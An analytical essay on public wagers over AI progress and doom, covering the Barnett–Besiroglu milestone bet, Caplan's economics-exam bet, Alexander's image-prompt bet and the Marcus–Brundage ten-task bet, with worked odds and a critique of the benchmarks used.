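Zach Stein-Perlman, another reader of Grilo's post, told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about €15,000 in four years. That is an annual interest rate of about 10.7 percent, roughly half the rate he pays under the bet, which also adds inflation.

A high chance of doom doesn't justify the higher rate. Colbourn would repay only if the world survives, whether he borrows at that rate or from a bank, so even someone who is 99 percent sure of extinction should choose the cheaper loan.

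Colbourn answered that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate might rise above 15 percent and he might lose his collateral. Over 3.67 years, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10 percent and €16,700 at 15 percent. Both are less than the €20,000 plus inflation that he owes Grilo, so the objection holds if we ignore the loan's extra risks.

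He also argued that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. That is a reason to borrow, but a bank loan would have supplied the money just as early. His main reason for betting was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is", which a bank loan wouldn't have done. On these figures, he was paying between €3,300 and €5,800, before inflation, for a public demonstration of his beliefs.

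One reader thought it slightly bad when people present bets as judgements about the facts while hoping that publicity will make up for the expected loss. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss. He thought his investments might more than double, and he put the chance of never having to repay at 50 percent, which makes his expected repayment €10,000 plus inflation, about what he received. The bet is therefore reasonable evidence that he takes doom seriously, but poor evidence of how likely he thinks it is, because he also values the publicity.

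Caplan has said he has never met anyone who fears AI doom and claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thinks people with that fear would borrow this way if they took their own view seriously. This seems too strong, because banks lend against income, and someone who gives doom a 50 percent chance still sees a 50 percent chance of living with the debt. The argument is stronger against people who are nearly certain of doom.

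### Shorter contracts

Two people could reduce several of these problems by agreeing to a series of two-year contracts instead of one long bet. At a 5 percent return, keeping the stakes in escrow for two years raises the break-even probability from 50 percent to 55 percent, compared with 81 percent for ten years. If one bettor doesn't pay, the other loses the winnings from at most one contract. They can also change the odds or stop betting as they learn more.

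A believer might give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and a sceptic 10 percent. If each thinks the chance is the same in every two-year period until AGI arrives, the believer's probability for each two-year contract is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or 12.9 percent, and the sceptic's is 2.1 percent. The believer could stake $7 against the sceptic's $93. By their own estimates, the believer would expect to gain about $6 per contract and the sceptic about $5.

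The believer will probably lose the first few contracts even if he is right, so those losses would be weak evidence against him. Few people think the chance of AGI is the same every year, and someone who expects it around 2034 might bet very little in 2026 and more later. If AGI makes money worthless, the believer still can't enjoy winning the last contract. Bets on things that should happen before AGI, such as rising unemployment among programmers, avoid this problem, but the two people have to agree on what those things are.

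### Forecasters who do bet

Some forecasters with short timelines have accepted bets. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published AI 2027, took them for a while, though it no longer seems to be taking new ones. One reader of deBoer's newsletter reports having bet the group that American GDP wouldn't grow by more than an average of 20 percent a year over any five-year period ending before the bet expires in 2030. The reader set that threshold by multiplying the fastest five-year growth rate on record, about 13.3 percent a year up to 1943, by 1.5. Growth at 20 percent a year would make the economy two and a half times as large in five years. The reader didn't give the odds, so the bet doesn't show how likely the group thought such growth was.

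Sceptics can be slow to accept too. Colbourn had been offering on X a bet like the one Grilo took for about a year before Grilo accepted, and Grilo had heard of the offer only two months earlier. Once Grilo published the terms, several other people asked Colbourn for the same bet, for up to $10,000, and one asked about $250,000. Colbourn was open to betting another $10,000, but wanted the bet to run for five years this time. He preferred to bet through donations, which would require less trust, and thought the signal would be stronger if his next opponent came from outside the effective altruism community.

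## What did the AI bets that have been settled show?

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong claimed there was more than a 30 percent chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Its author urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI risk, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They later paid out, and Barnett published a list of his mistakes.

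### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu didn't bet on AGI itself. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would meet at most one of them:

- score above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects
- use more than 10³⁰ calculations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud rental prices, to train a single model
- score above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, without a calculator
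- solve more than 80 percent of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each
- win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)
- wash dishes, unload them from a dishwasher and put them away without breaking any, in less than 120 percent of the time a person takes
- drive a Tesla with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

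The rules required a public video or report showing that the robot's error rate was below 1 percent. Tesla had to publish figures that included mistakes a human driver had stepped in to prevent. A test score didn't count if developers had trained the AI on some of the test questions.

Two forum members accepted the bet. Tomás B. put up $500 against the pair's $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Another reader thought he had accepted by replying to the post, but about a year later he learned that Barnett had never counted him as a participant.

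Readers' forecasts varied widely. One reader, who worked with robots, expected AI to meet none of the milestones by 2026, while another expected it to meet all seven by 2024.

### Why a 30 percent believer might refuse

One reader objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it responded to. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30 percent chance has no obvious reason to take a bet that breaks even at 50 percent, like Tomás B.'s, or at 75 percent, like Helm-Burger's. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post's author should have given them a much higher probability than 30 percent.

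How much higher depends on what the author expected in the other 70 percent of cases. Suppose dangerous AI would certainly meet two milestones by 2030. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30 percent chance would then break even on Helm-Burger's terms only if they expected AI that wasn't dangerous to meet two milestones in 64 percent of the remaining cases, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.75. On Tomás B.'s terms, the figure is only 29 percent. But his deadline came less than four years after the post, near the start of its three-to-seven-year window, so dangerous AI might well have arrived too late to win him the bet. Someone who sincerely held the post's view could therefore have refused either bet.

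The post's author, who had by then retracted it, added that only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely in the scenario behind the post. In that scenario, AI became dangerous by being extremely good at writing software, but might still be bad at driving and handling dishes.

Other readers complained that the offer conceded too much, because anyone who would bet against such feats by 2026 only at equal stakes must already have short timelines. Barnett answered that there was a "huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and having a large effect on the economy. He also said he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He could believe this and still make the bet, because he needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even.

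### How Barnett came to concede

In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored just over 50 percent on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9 percent. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a difficult test. He then downloaded it and found that many of the problems were routine. The old record was also misleading, because it came from GPT-2, a small model, and the researchers who set it had not fine-tuned a larger one.

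Within about three months, Barnett had lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet. At those probabilities, his expected gain from each bet had fallen to zero.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. AI had not clearly met any of the milestones by either date. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80 percent on all 57 subjects. He wanted to settle the bet quickly, thought any win would probably be on a technicality, and was tired of premature claims of victory. One reader had argued that Britain's plan for a £900 million supercomputer might soon decide the bet, although the rules required a single training run to cost that much. One of the winners took the money but said he might return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly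 in our favor".

In his retrospective, Barnett criticised almost every milestone he had chosen:

- On MMLU, he had thought that guessing would score 20 percent, but each question has four options, so it scores 25. He now thought 80 percent was a modest score. A reader disagreed, noting that experts score about 90 percent and average people only about 35.
- The computing used for training had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years would bring seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase, which was easily enough to lose him that milestone.
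- About 80 percent of the MATH problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition, by his estimate.
- APPS accepted some programs that passed its checks but were wrong.
- His source on the difficulty of the IMO, Paul Christiano, may have exaggerated how hard it is to win gold.
- He had wanted the Tesla milestone to represent human-level driving, but most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

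The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still thought he had been right about.

The "at most one" rule made these errors matter more. If the seven milestones were independent and each had a 23 percent chance, AI would meet two or more of them about half the time. Barnett could therefore have been right to think each milestone unlikely and still have made a bad bet at equal stakes. The milestones weren't independent, since the same advance can help with several tests, and this probably improved his odds a little.

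### Which milestones had AI met by 2026?

The concessions did not settle whether Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost under their own rules. In early 2025 Manifold's market on that question, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, was still open, and traders put the pair's chance for 2026 at 8 percent. Under a strict reading of the rules, the result is closer than that price suggests.

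| Milestone | Met by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| MMLU, above 80 percent on every subject | Probably not |
| Training run of 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion | Unclear |
| MATH, above 90 percent | Yes |
| APPS, above 80 percent | Unclear |
| IMO gold medal | Yes |
| Dishwashing robot | Apparently not |
| Tesla, 100,000 miles per major mistake | Apparently not |

OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95 percent on MATH in 2024. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's IMO problems, which were new, so they couldn't have been in the training data. These two milestones, both in mathematics, were just enough for Tomás B. to win.

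The losing side could have disputed the MATH result. One reader cited a study in which models did worse when researchers changed the numbers in the problems, which might mean the models had memorised the originals. Another replied that new numbers can make a problem harder for people too, and that the researchers hadn't tested people on the altered versions. If a judge had thrown out the MATH result, the bet would have depended on the unclear milestones.

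MMLU is the strangest case, because readers had expected it to be among the easiest. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 questions from each subject and found faults in 57 of those on virology. The official answer was wrong for about a third of the virology questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would score at most about 70 percent. The best models tested by mid-2024 scored 60 percent against the official answers, but up to 93 percent on the questions without faults.

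OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 beat the earlier GPT-4o on 54 of the 57 subjects, but knowing more virology doesn't help a model on questions where the answer key is wrong. To pass 80 percent, a model would have to give many of the same wrong answers as the key. It would most likely do that only if it had seen the test, which the rules against cheating forbid. As written, the milestone may never be met without cheating, although Barnett thought it was too easy.

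The computing milestone had a different drafting problem: its two alternatives were far from equal. If a processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, $1 billion buys about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is roughly 2,000 times fewer than 10³⁰, so the larger figure was irrelevant in practice. The largest training runs of 2025 may have come close to the smaller figure, but AI companies rarely publish the details, so a judge would have needed estimates. Barnett also admitted to carelessness in the clause that adjusts the cost for inflation.

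Programming models had become far better by 2026, but the rules required a public document with an APPS score, and developers had largely moved on to other tests. Barnett had written in a comment on the Manifold market that only something weird, such as people no longer publishing results on his benchmarks, would save him. One reader later claimed that AI had met every benchmark and maths milestone, which is true of the spirit of the bet but not clearly of its wording. The post's author had picked out MMLU and APPS as likely to be met, and they are the two test scores that remain in doubt.

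The Tesla milestone has also gone unmet for longer than Barnett expected in 2023. Tesla does not appear to have published the figures the rules required, so even an excellent car could have failed to qualify.

### Caplan's economics exams

Barnett took the opposite side in his next bet. In late 2022 ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan concluded that AI was overrated. He relied on base rates, meaning how often similar things have turned out a certain way in the past. He estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

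Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five; otherwise, Caplan wins $500. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an older midterm. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. The terms don't explicitly provide for returning it if he wins, though the bet would be pointless for him otherwise.

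GPT-4 came out about two months later. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. An A required 60, and only three students had scored higher. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, and he wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

GPT-4 got 10 out of 10 on both questions about what a particular economist had argued, but it averaged just over 5 on the other four true-or-false questions. It got 3 on a question about whether licensing raises mechanics' wages, because it failed to apply basic supply and demand. Its A on the exam showed that it knew the course material well, but its economic reasoning was still inconsistent.

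Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam was in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him it was not, and he tried a newer exam from a different course. Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, reported a score of 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A. Two days later, The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) reported that the same model scored 4 out of 90 on questions from a second-year course at the University of Rochester. The outcome of Barnett's bet would have looked much less certain if he had made it with that course's professor.

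In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett also graded the first exam, trying to be as nitpicky as Caplan. He gave it an A too, though not by a huge margin, and wasn't yet sure that current AI could win him the bet.

Caplan didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That is about right for a very capable AI. One with an independent 90 percent chance of an A on each exam would get at least five out of six 89 percent of the time, leaving Caplan an 11 percent chance. Manifold's traders gave him 7 percent in early 2025. Barnett had conceded his own bet in March 2023, once he thought he would very probably lose. Caplan had less reason to hurry, since he was holding Barnett's money and, as he pointed out, inflation was eroding the value of the repayment. The bet formally remains open, and Caplan does not appear to have conceded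 since.

### Alexander's five pictures

Scott Alexander made his bet in June 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could produce striking images but often muddled the instructions. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Combining the parts of a description correctly is called compositionality. Alexander expected the problem to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought solving it might require something close to full human intelligence, and they bet $100.

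They agreed on five prompts, which combined a style with an odd scene:

- stained glass showing a woman in a library, where the raven perched on her shoulder has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
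- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if at least one image was correct "in every particular" for at least three of the prompts. The writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

Alexander recounts that he claimed victory after three months, and his readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. The graders wanted a clear bell on the llama, a recognisable cathedral, and a basketball that was red rather than orange.

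| Images from | Best model checked | Prompts correct | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

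The January 2024 result also decided a forecasting contest, in which prediction markets had given Alexander a 62 percent chance of having won by the end of 2023. Some traders were furious. Even in 2025, Gwern had to judge whether the basketball counted as red, and he accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The rule about ten images was more generous than it looks. A model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one of ten images right, and a 77 percent chance of doing so for three or more of the five prompts. An unreliable model could therefore probably have won. Chen's strict graders were useful for this reason, and Alexander later agreed that the earlier models had got some scenes right by coincidence. ChatGPT 4o got all five on its first try, so it would have passed a much harder test.

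Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was too optimistic. He had expected the problem to go away within months, and it took between two and a half and three years. He won because the bet had a three-year deadline, and would have lost to Vitor if he had bet on his original forecast.

### Proxies fall before the thing they stand for

People disagree about whether AI will become generally intelligent or transform the economy, but they bet on exams and pictures as proxies because those are easier to judge. Barnett chose benchmarks because people with very different views would accept them. He thought even those who expected AI to have almost no economic effect before a sudden takeoff would expect it to do well on benchmarks first.

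This makes a bet easier to agree on but less informative, because an outcome that both sides expect does little to decide between them. Suppose someone gives short timelines a 30 percent chance, and thinks AI would have a 95 percent chance of meeting two of the seven milestones if timelines are short and a 60 percent chance if they are long. If AI meets them, she should raise her belief in short timelines to only about 40 percent. If it fails, she should lower it to about 5 percent. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a milestone falls well short of AGI. Similarly, a machine that can't learn chess probably isn't generally intelligent, but one that beats the world champion may be unable to do anything else.

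After the concession, one reader told Barnett he should now accept that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029, since his bet had failed to rule it out. The figures above don't support nearly so strong a conclusion, and Barnett also disagreed. In 2022, after the Minerva result, he had said that his median date for AGI "only advanced by a few years", because he had learned more about how easy MATH was than about how good AI was.

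His larger belief eventually moved. In 2023 he said that over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The second date moved by more years, but the expected wait for excellent exam scores fell by more than three quarters, while the wait for transformation fell by about half. He said his basic model of the world hadn't changed, since regulation or war could still delay the effects of very impressive software. In his Manifold comment, he said more bluntly that his timelines had been too long.

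Caplan's views were similarly divided. GPT-4's grade persuaded him that AI was an exception to his rule about overhyped technology, but when he announced his second bet on the end of the world in 2026, he wrote that he scoffed at the idea of AI causing human extinction. These views are consistent, because an A in labour economics is weak evidence about extinction. When he first announced the exam bet, a reader pointed out that what AI does in school overlaps very little with the skills people need at work.

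The picture bet also did little to settle the larger argument. Alexander took the result as support for his view that understanding is just very deep pattern-matching. But he also tried a harder prompt, with a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven holding a key, and ChatGPT 4o couldn't get it quite right. He conceded that a smart human could follow an arbitrarily complicated description. Marcus, who had criticised image generators for years, complained that his own harder tests remained mostly unsolved, and another reader pointed out that the bet had been with Vitor, not Marcus.

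Bettors can choose a measure closer to what they disagree about, but then they usually have to wait longer. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet on the size of the world economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky's break-even probability is about 17 percent, and output would have to grow by about 7.2 percent a year for 20 years to quadruple by the deadline. Quadrupled output would clearly be more than a better exam score, but the bet may take two decades to settle, and under its terms Caplan himself decides who won.

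### Who made these bets?

These cases involve only seven bettors, most of them readers or writers of a few closely connected blogs and forums where people already admire betting. The stakes ran from $100 to $1,500. Barnett appears twice, once betting on faster AI progress and once on slower. People who volunteer to bet in public, and then write thousands of words about losing, may be unusually willing to learn from their mistakes. Without a comparison group of similar forecasters who didn't bet, these cases can't show that bets improve forecasting in general.

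Barnett's case also gives some evidence against the claim that money makes forecasters more careful, which is one reason people give for betting. He had up to $1,000 at risk when he published the offer, but he had not looked through the MATH problems. He did so after Minerva's score surprised him, and he might have done the same if he had published an ordinary forecast. The people on the other side weren't much more careful. Barnett was surprised that so few wanted to bet against him, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor. One reader suspected that people with short timelines didn't really believe in them. Barnett's explanation was that few people, himself included, had realised how weak the tests were.

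In all three bets, the person who expected faster progress has won or is well ahead. But the bets began within about ten months of each other, just before language and image models improved unusually fast, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They don't establish that optimists about AI generally win their bets.

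## What does the running bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage test?

On 30 December 2024, eight months after Musk ignored Marcus's challenge, Miles Brundage accepted a version of it. Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, most recently as its senior adviser on AGI readiness, and had left in October. He expects AI to advance very quickly by default, though he isn't sure this is good and thinks there should be "brakes". The bet runs until the end of 2027. Several of its tasks are probably harder than general intelligence, whereas Barnett's milestones turned out to be easier.

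### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from lists that Marcus had written for earlier offers. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. AI has to be able to:

1. watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters
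2. read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in *The New York Times*, without obvious fabrications
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
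6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage thought ordinary adults could do four of these and experts another two. They said the other four, evidently the last four on the list, push the limits of the most proficient people. AI must also produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement.

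Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three call for prize-level books, screenplays or discoveries, so he needs AI to do at least one of those even if it can do all seven ordinary and expert tasks. One reader offered to join Marcus's side at a threshold of seven or even six, which Brundage could meet without any prize-level work.

The rules don't allow ten completely separate systems, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, since Marcus and Brundage reasoned that nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. A panel that both men must agree on will decide how general the successful systems are. The panel can also count a task that nobody has attempted, perhaps because there's no money in it, if AI could have done it at modest cost.

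Testing AI on all ten tasks at the suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task would cost up to $10 million and take up to 100 person-weeks, to settle a bet with total stakes of $22,000. The judges will probably have to rely on other people's tests and estimate the results those tests don't cover.

Marcus and Brundage later narrowed the mathematics task, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. AI now has to translate only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that someone could connect to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. They did not specify how many extra pages to allow. AI succeeds if it translates 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

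They described this as a softening, but a perfect score is still hard to get. A system that gets 95 percent of such papers right has a 36 percent chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰). For an even chance, it would need to get about 96.6 percent right.

### What the odds say about each man

If AI can do fewer than eight tasks, Brundage must give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it can do eight or more, Marcus must give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Counting the donations as ordinary winnings and losses, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or 90.9 percent. He would gain $900 on average at 95 percent and lose $2,400 on average at 80 percent.

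This is a lot of confidence for a bet with such a high threshold. Suppose AI was certain to manage the seven tasks that don't call for prize-level work. Brundage would then need one of the other three. If these were independent, each would need about a 55 percent chance of success to give him a 90.9 percent chance overall (1 − 0.45³). If AI failed at one of the seven, he would need two of the three, and each would have to be about 81 percent likely to give him the same overall chance.

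Marcus's acceptance shows much less about his beliefs. He gains on average whenever Brundage's chance of winning is below 90.9 percent, so he could have accepted whether he thought AI would probably succeed or almost certainly fail. In a note, he and Brundage wrote that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning. At that probability, he would lose $16,260 on average under his terms. The forecast is too old to be a good guide to his chances now, but it shows how much more confident he was than the crowd shortly after he made the bet.

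### What is left to lose

Marcus and Brundage each pledged to donate his stated sum whoever wins, so in effect the bet decides who directs the combined $22,000. If Brundage wins, he will still give $20,000, but to a charity he chooses.

Suppose each man values a dollar given to the other's charity at a fraction w of a dollar given to his own, and both would have donated the money anyway. Winning is then worth $2,000(1 − w) to Brundage, and losing costs him $20,000(1 − w). The ratio is still ten to one, so his break-even probability stays at 90.9 percent, but both amounts shrink as w approaches 1. If w is 0.8, he risks the equivalent of $4,000 and Marcus risks $400. If they would choose the same charity, neither has anything to lose.

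If Brundage wouldn't otherwise have donated, the pledge costs him money. But he pays it whether his forecast is right or wrong, so it gives him no reason to forecast carefully.

The remaining stake is mostly reputation. Brundage works on AI policy and Marcus has spent years criticising generative AI, so both have a professional interest in being right about its progress. They wrote that the pledge reflected the spirit of the bet, which was to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions. Tabarrok's tax on insincere forecasts still applies, but Brundage's penalty for losing would mainly be embarrassment.

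### Films, novels and obituaries

There is surprisingly little public evidence on whether AI can do some of the tasks that ordinary adults can do. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that he was correct, and that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task but not any four.

In September 2026, Marcus gave "not make stuff up" as his first example of something people can usually do but machines still struggle with. If he's right, Brundage could lose three tasks, because the rules on films, obituaries and legal briefs all forbid fabrication. But Marcus cited no test, and the three rules aren't equally strict. An obituary fails only if it contains "obvious" fabrications, so one with a wrong date might pass, while a film summary must not include anything that didn't happen.

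Knowing what did happen in a film can be difficult too. One reader had argued over the holidays about how far the Baroness in *The Sound of Music* is meant to seem sympathetic to the Nazis, and people who had seen the film more than five times couldn't settle it. Someone, evidently Marcus, replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side. He added that he wasn't a judge.

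Another reader was less forgiving about the end of *No Country for Old Men*, where the killer visits a woman and checks the soles of his boots as he leaves. The first reader had said that many people consider the ending open, but this reader thought an AI that failed to work out that he had killed her was "certainly not AGI".

The judges will also need films and novels newer than the model's training data, since a model may otherwise have learned the plot from reviews. A reader suggested a harder version of the novel task: having AI read a new murder mystery and identify the killer. Many attentive people would fail that, so it would go beyond what the bet requires.

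### Unfamiliar video games

AI has improved very quickly at learning new games, at least simple ones. In March 2026, the leading models scored 0.5 percent or less on ARC-AGI-3. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

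The benchmark penalises wasted moves, so 62.7 percent is better than it looks. A model that finished every level in about 26 percent more moves than the typical successful person would score about the same, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. The higher score should probably count too, because the bet allows some tailoring and managing a model's memory is useful for many tasks.

But these games are silent puzzles on a small grid, and the bet requires AI to learn "almost any" new video game, which seems to include fast three-dimensional games with speech and a story. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for PC games. This suggests that Erdil thinks AI can't do so yet.

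Erdil isn't especially optimistic about AI in general, since his median date for full automation is 2040. Beating every game on Steam is also much harder than learning the basics of most new ones. If Erdil is even roughly right, Brundage should win this task before the deadline.

### Legal briefs and code

A single good legal brief would be weak evidence of ability. One reader complained that the bet doesn't require repeatable results, so somebody could generate many briefs and show the judges one that happened to contain no invented cases. The wording supports the complaint, because "reliably" appears in the tasks on novels and code but not in the one on briefs.

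Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and each citation has an independent 99 percent chance of being real. The AI would write a clean brief 82 percent of the time, but ten clean briefs in a row only 13 percent of the time. Software that looks up every citation could remove most of these errors. Another reader suggested a similar program that would report errors to the model before the user sees the answer. The bet allows tailoring, which would probably cover such a program. The judges would still have to decide whether the brief was persuasive, which can't be checked against a database.

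AI's progress in programming is easier to see. In May 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter cited, in *AI #169*, a complete rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Rust. The rewrite took nine days and came to more than a million lines, over 100 times the length the bet requires.

In a rewrite, though, the old program specifies in detail what the new one should do, and developers can run both and compare the results. Under the bet, AI has only a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert, who may not know what they want until they see it. The speed and size of the rewrite suggest that the length of the code is no longer the obstacle, but they don't show that AI can work out what a vague client needs.

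"Bug-free" is a harder condition. Professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, so a judge who took the word literally could fail almost any program. A more sensible judge might ask whether the program did what the user wanted and passed thorough tests. One reader pointed out that the task sets no minimum difficulty for the program. An operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and 10,000 lines can express much more in some programming languages than in others.

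### Formal proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is strong evidence that AI can write long formal proofs, and it makes the mathematics task the most likely to succeed among the four hardest tasks.

The release still doesn't meet the terms. The bet requires translating other people's published proofs, chosen from different areas, but these manuscripts contain the model's own results. A collection of successes also can't show how often the model failed, and the bet allows no failures in 20 papers. The next day, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor the failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step toward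 AGI or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no ability outside mathematics.

His second possibility would matter a great deal for AGI but much less for this task, which only involves mathematics. Anyone with access to the model could settle the question by giving it 20 suitable papers. Once Marcus and Brundage had set the page limit, this test would be easy to run and fairly objective compared with judging a screenplay.

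### Prize-level work

The rule requiring "little or no human involvement" is hard to reconcile with the rule allowing ten person-weeks of effort. Spending that time preparing a system might be acceptable, but using it to choose among the system's drafts and rewrite the weak chapters surely wouldn't be. Most real projects are likely to fall somewhere in between.

Brundage's best chance at a prize-level task is probably scientific discovery. *AI #169* described OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem as the first truly impressive mathematical result from an AI. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a set number of points on a flat surface. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts followed in October, and Levent Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis in November.

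If Alpöge's proof is correct, most mathematicians would consider it at least as important as a typical Nobel-winning discovery. Marcus would still have several good objections to counting it. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the bet has a separate mathematics task, which suggests that "scientific" might not include mathematics. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a proof might not shift any paradigm unless its methods were new and powerful. Alpöge also worked on the proof with Claude, and choosing the approach and correcting the model's mistakes would be far more than "little" human involvement.

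A reader of the original bet had raised a similar problem with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The reader thought a specialised AI like this might pass the discovery task, and noted that its developers had just won a Nobel Prize. But the developers were heavily involved in the work that won the prize.

People at the AI companies expect more. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* that 58 percent of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. He thought the share should have been far higher, because he considered such a discovery much more likely than not. The staff's opinion is worth something because they can see unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in Claude. The figure doesn't show how likely they think a discovery is, or whether they expect Claude to work alone.

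The books and screenplays look less promising for Brundage. The task calls for both fiction and non-fiction, and prize-winning non-fiction often depends on months of interviews and archive visits. In *AI #190*, also from October, Mowshowitz wrote that AI's writing "still needs work", but that the literary world "keeps getting exposed". In May he had called the Commonwealth literary prize "fake slop" ("slop" is a common term for poor AI-generated text). His comments suggest that some AI-written work has been getting past literary judges.

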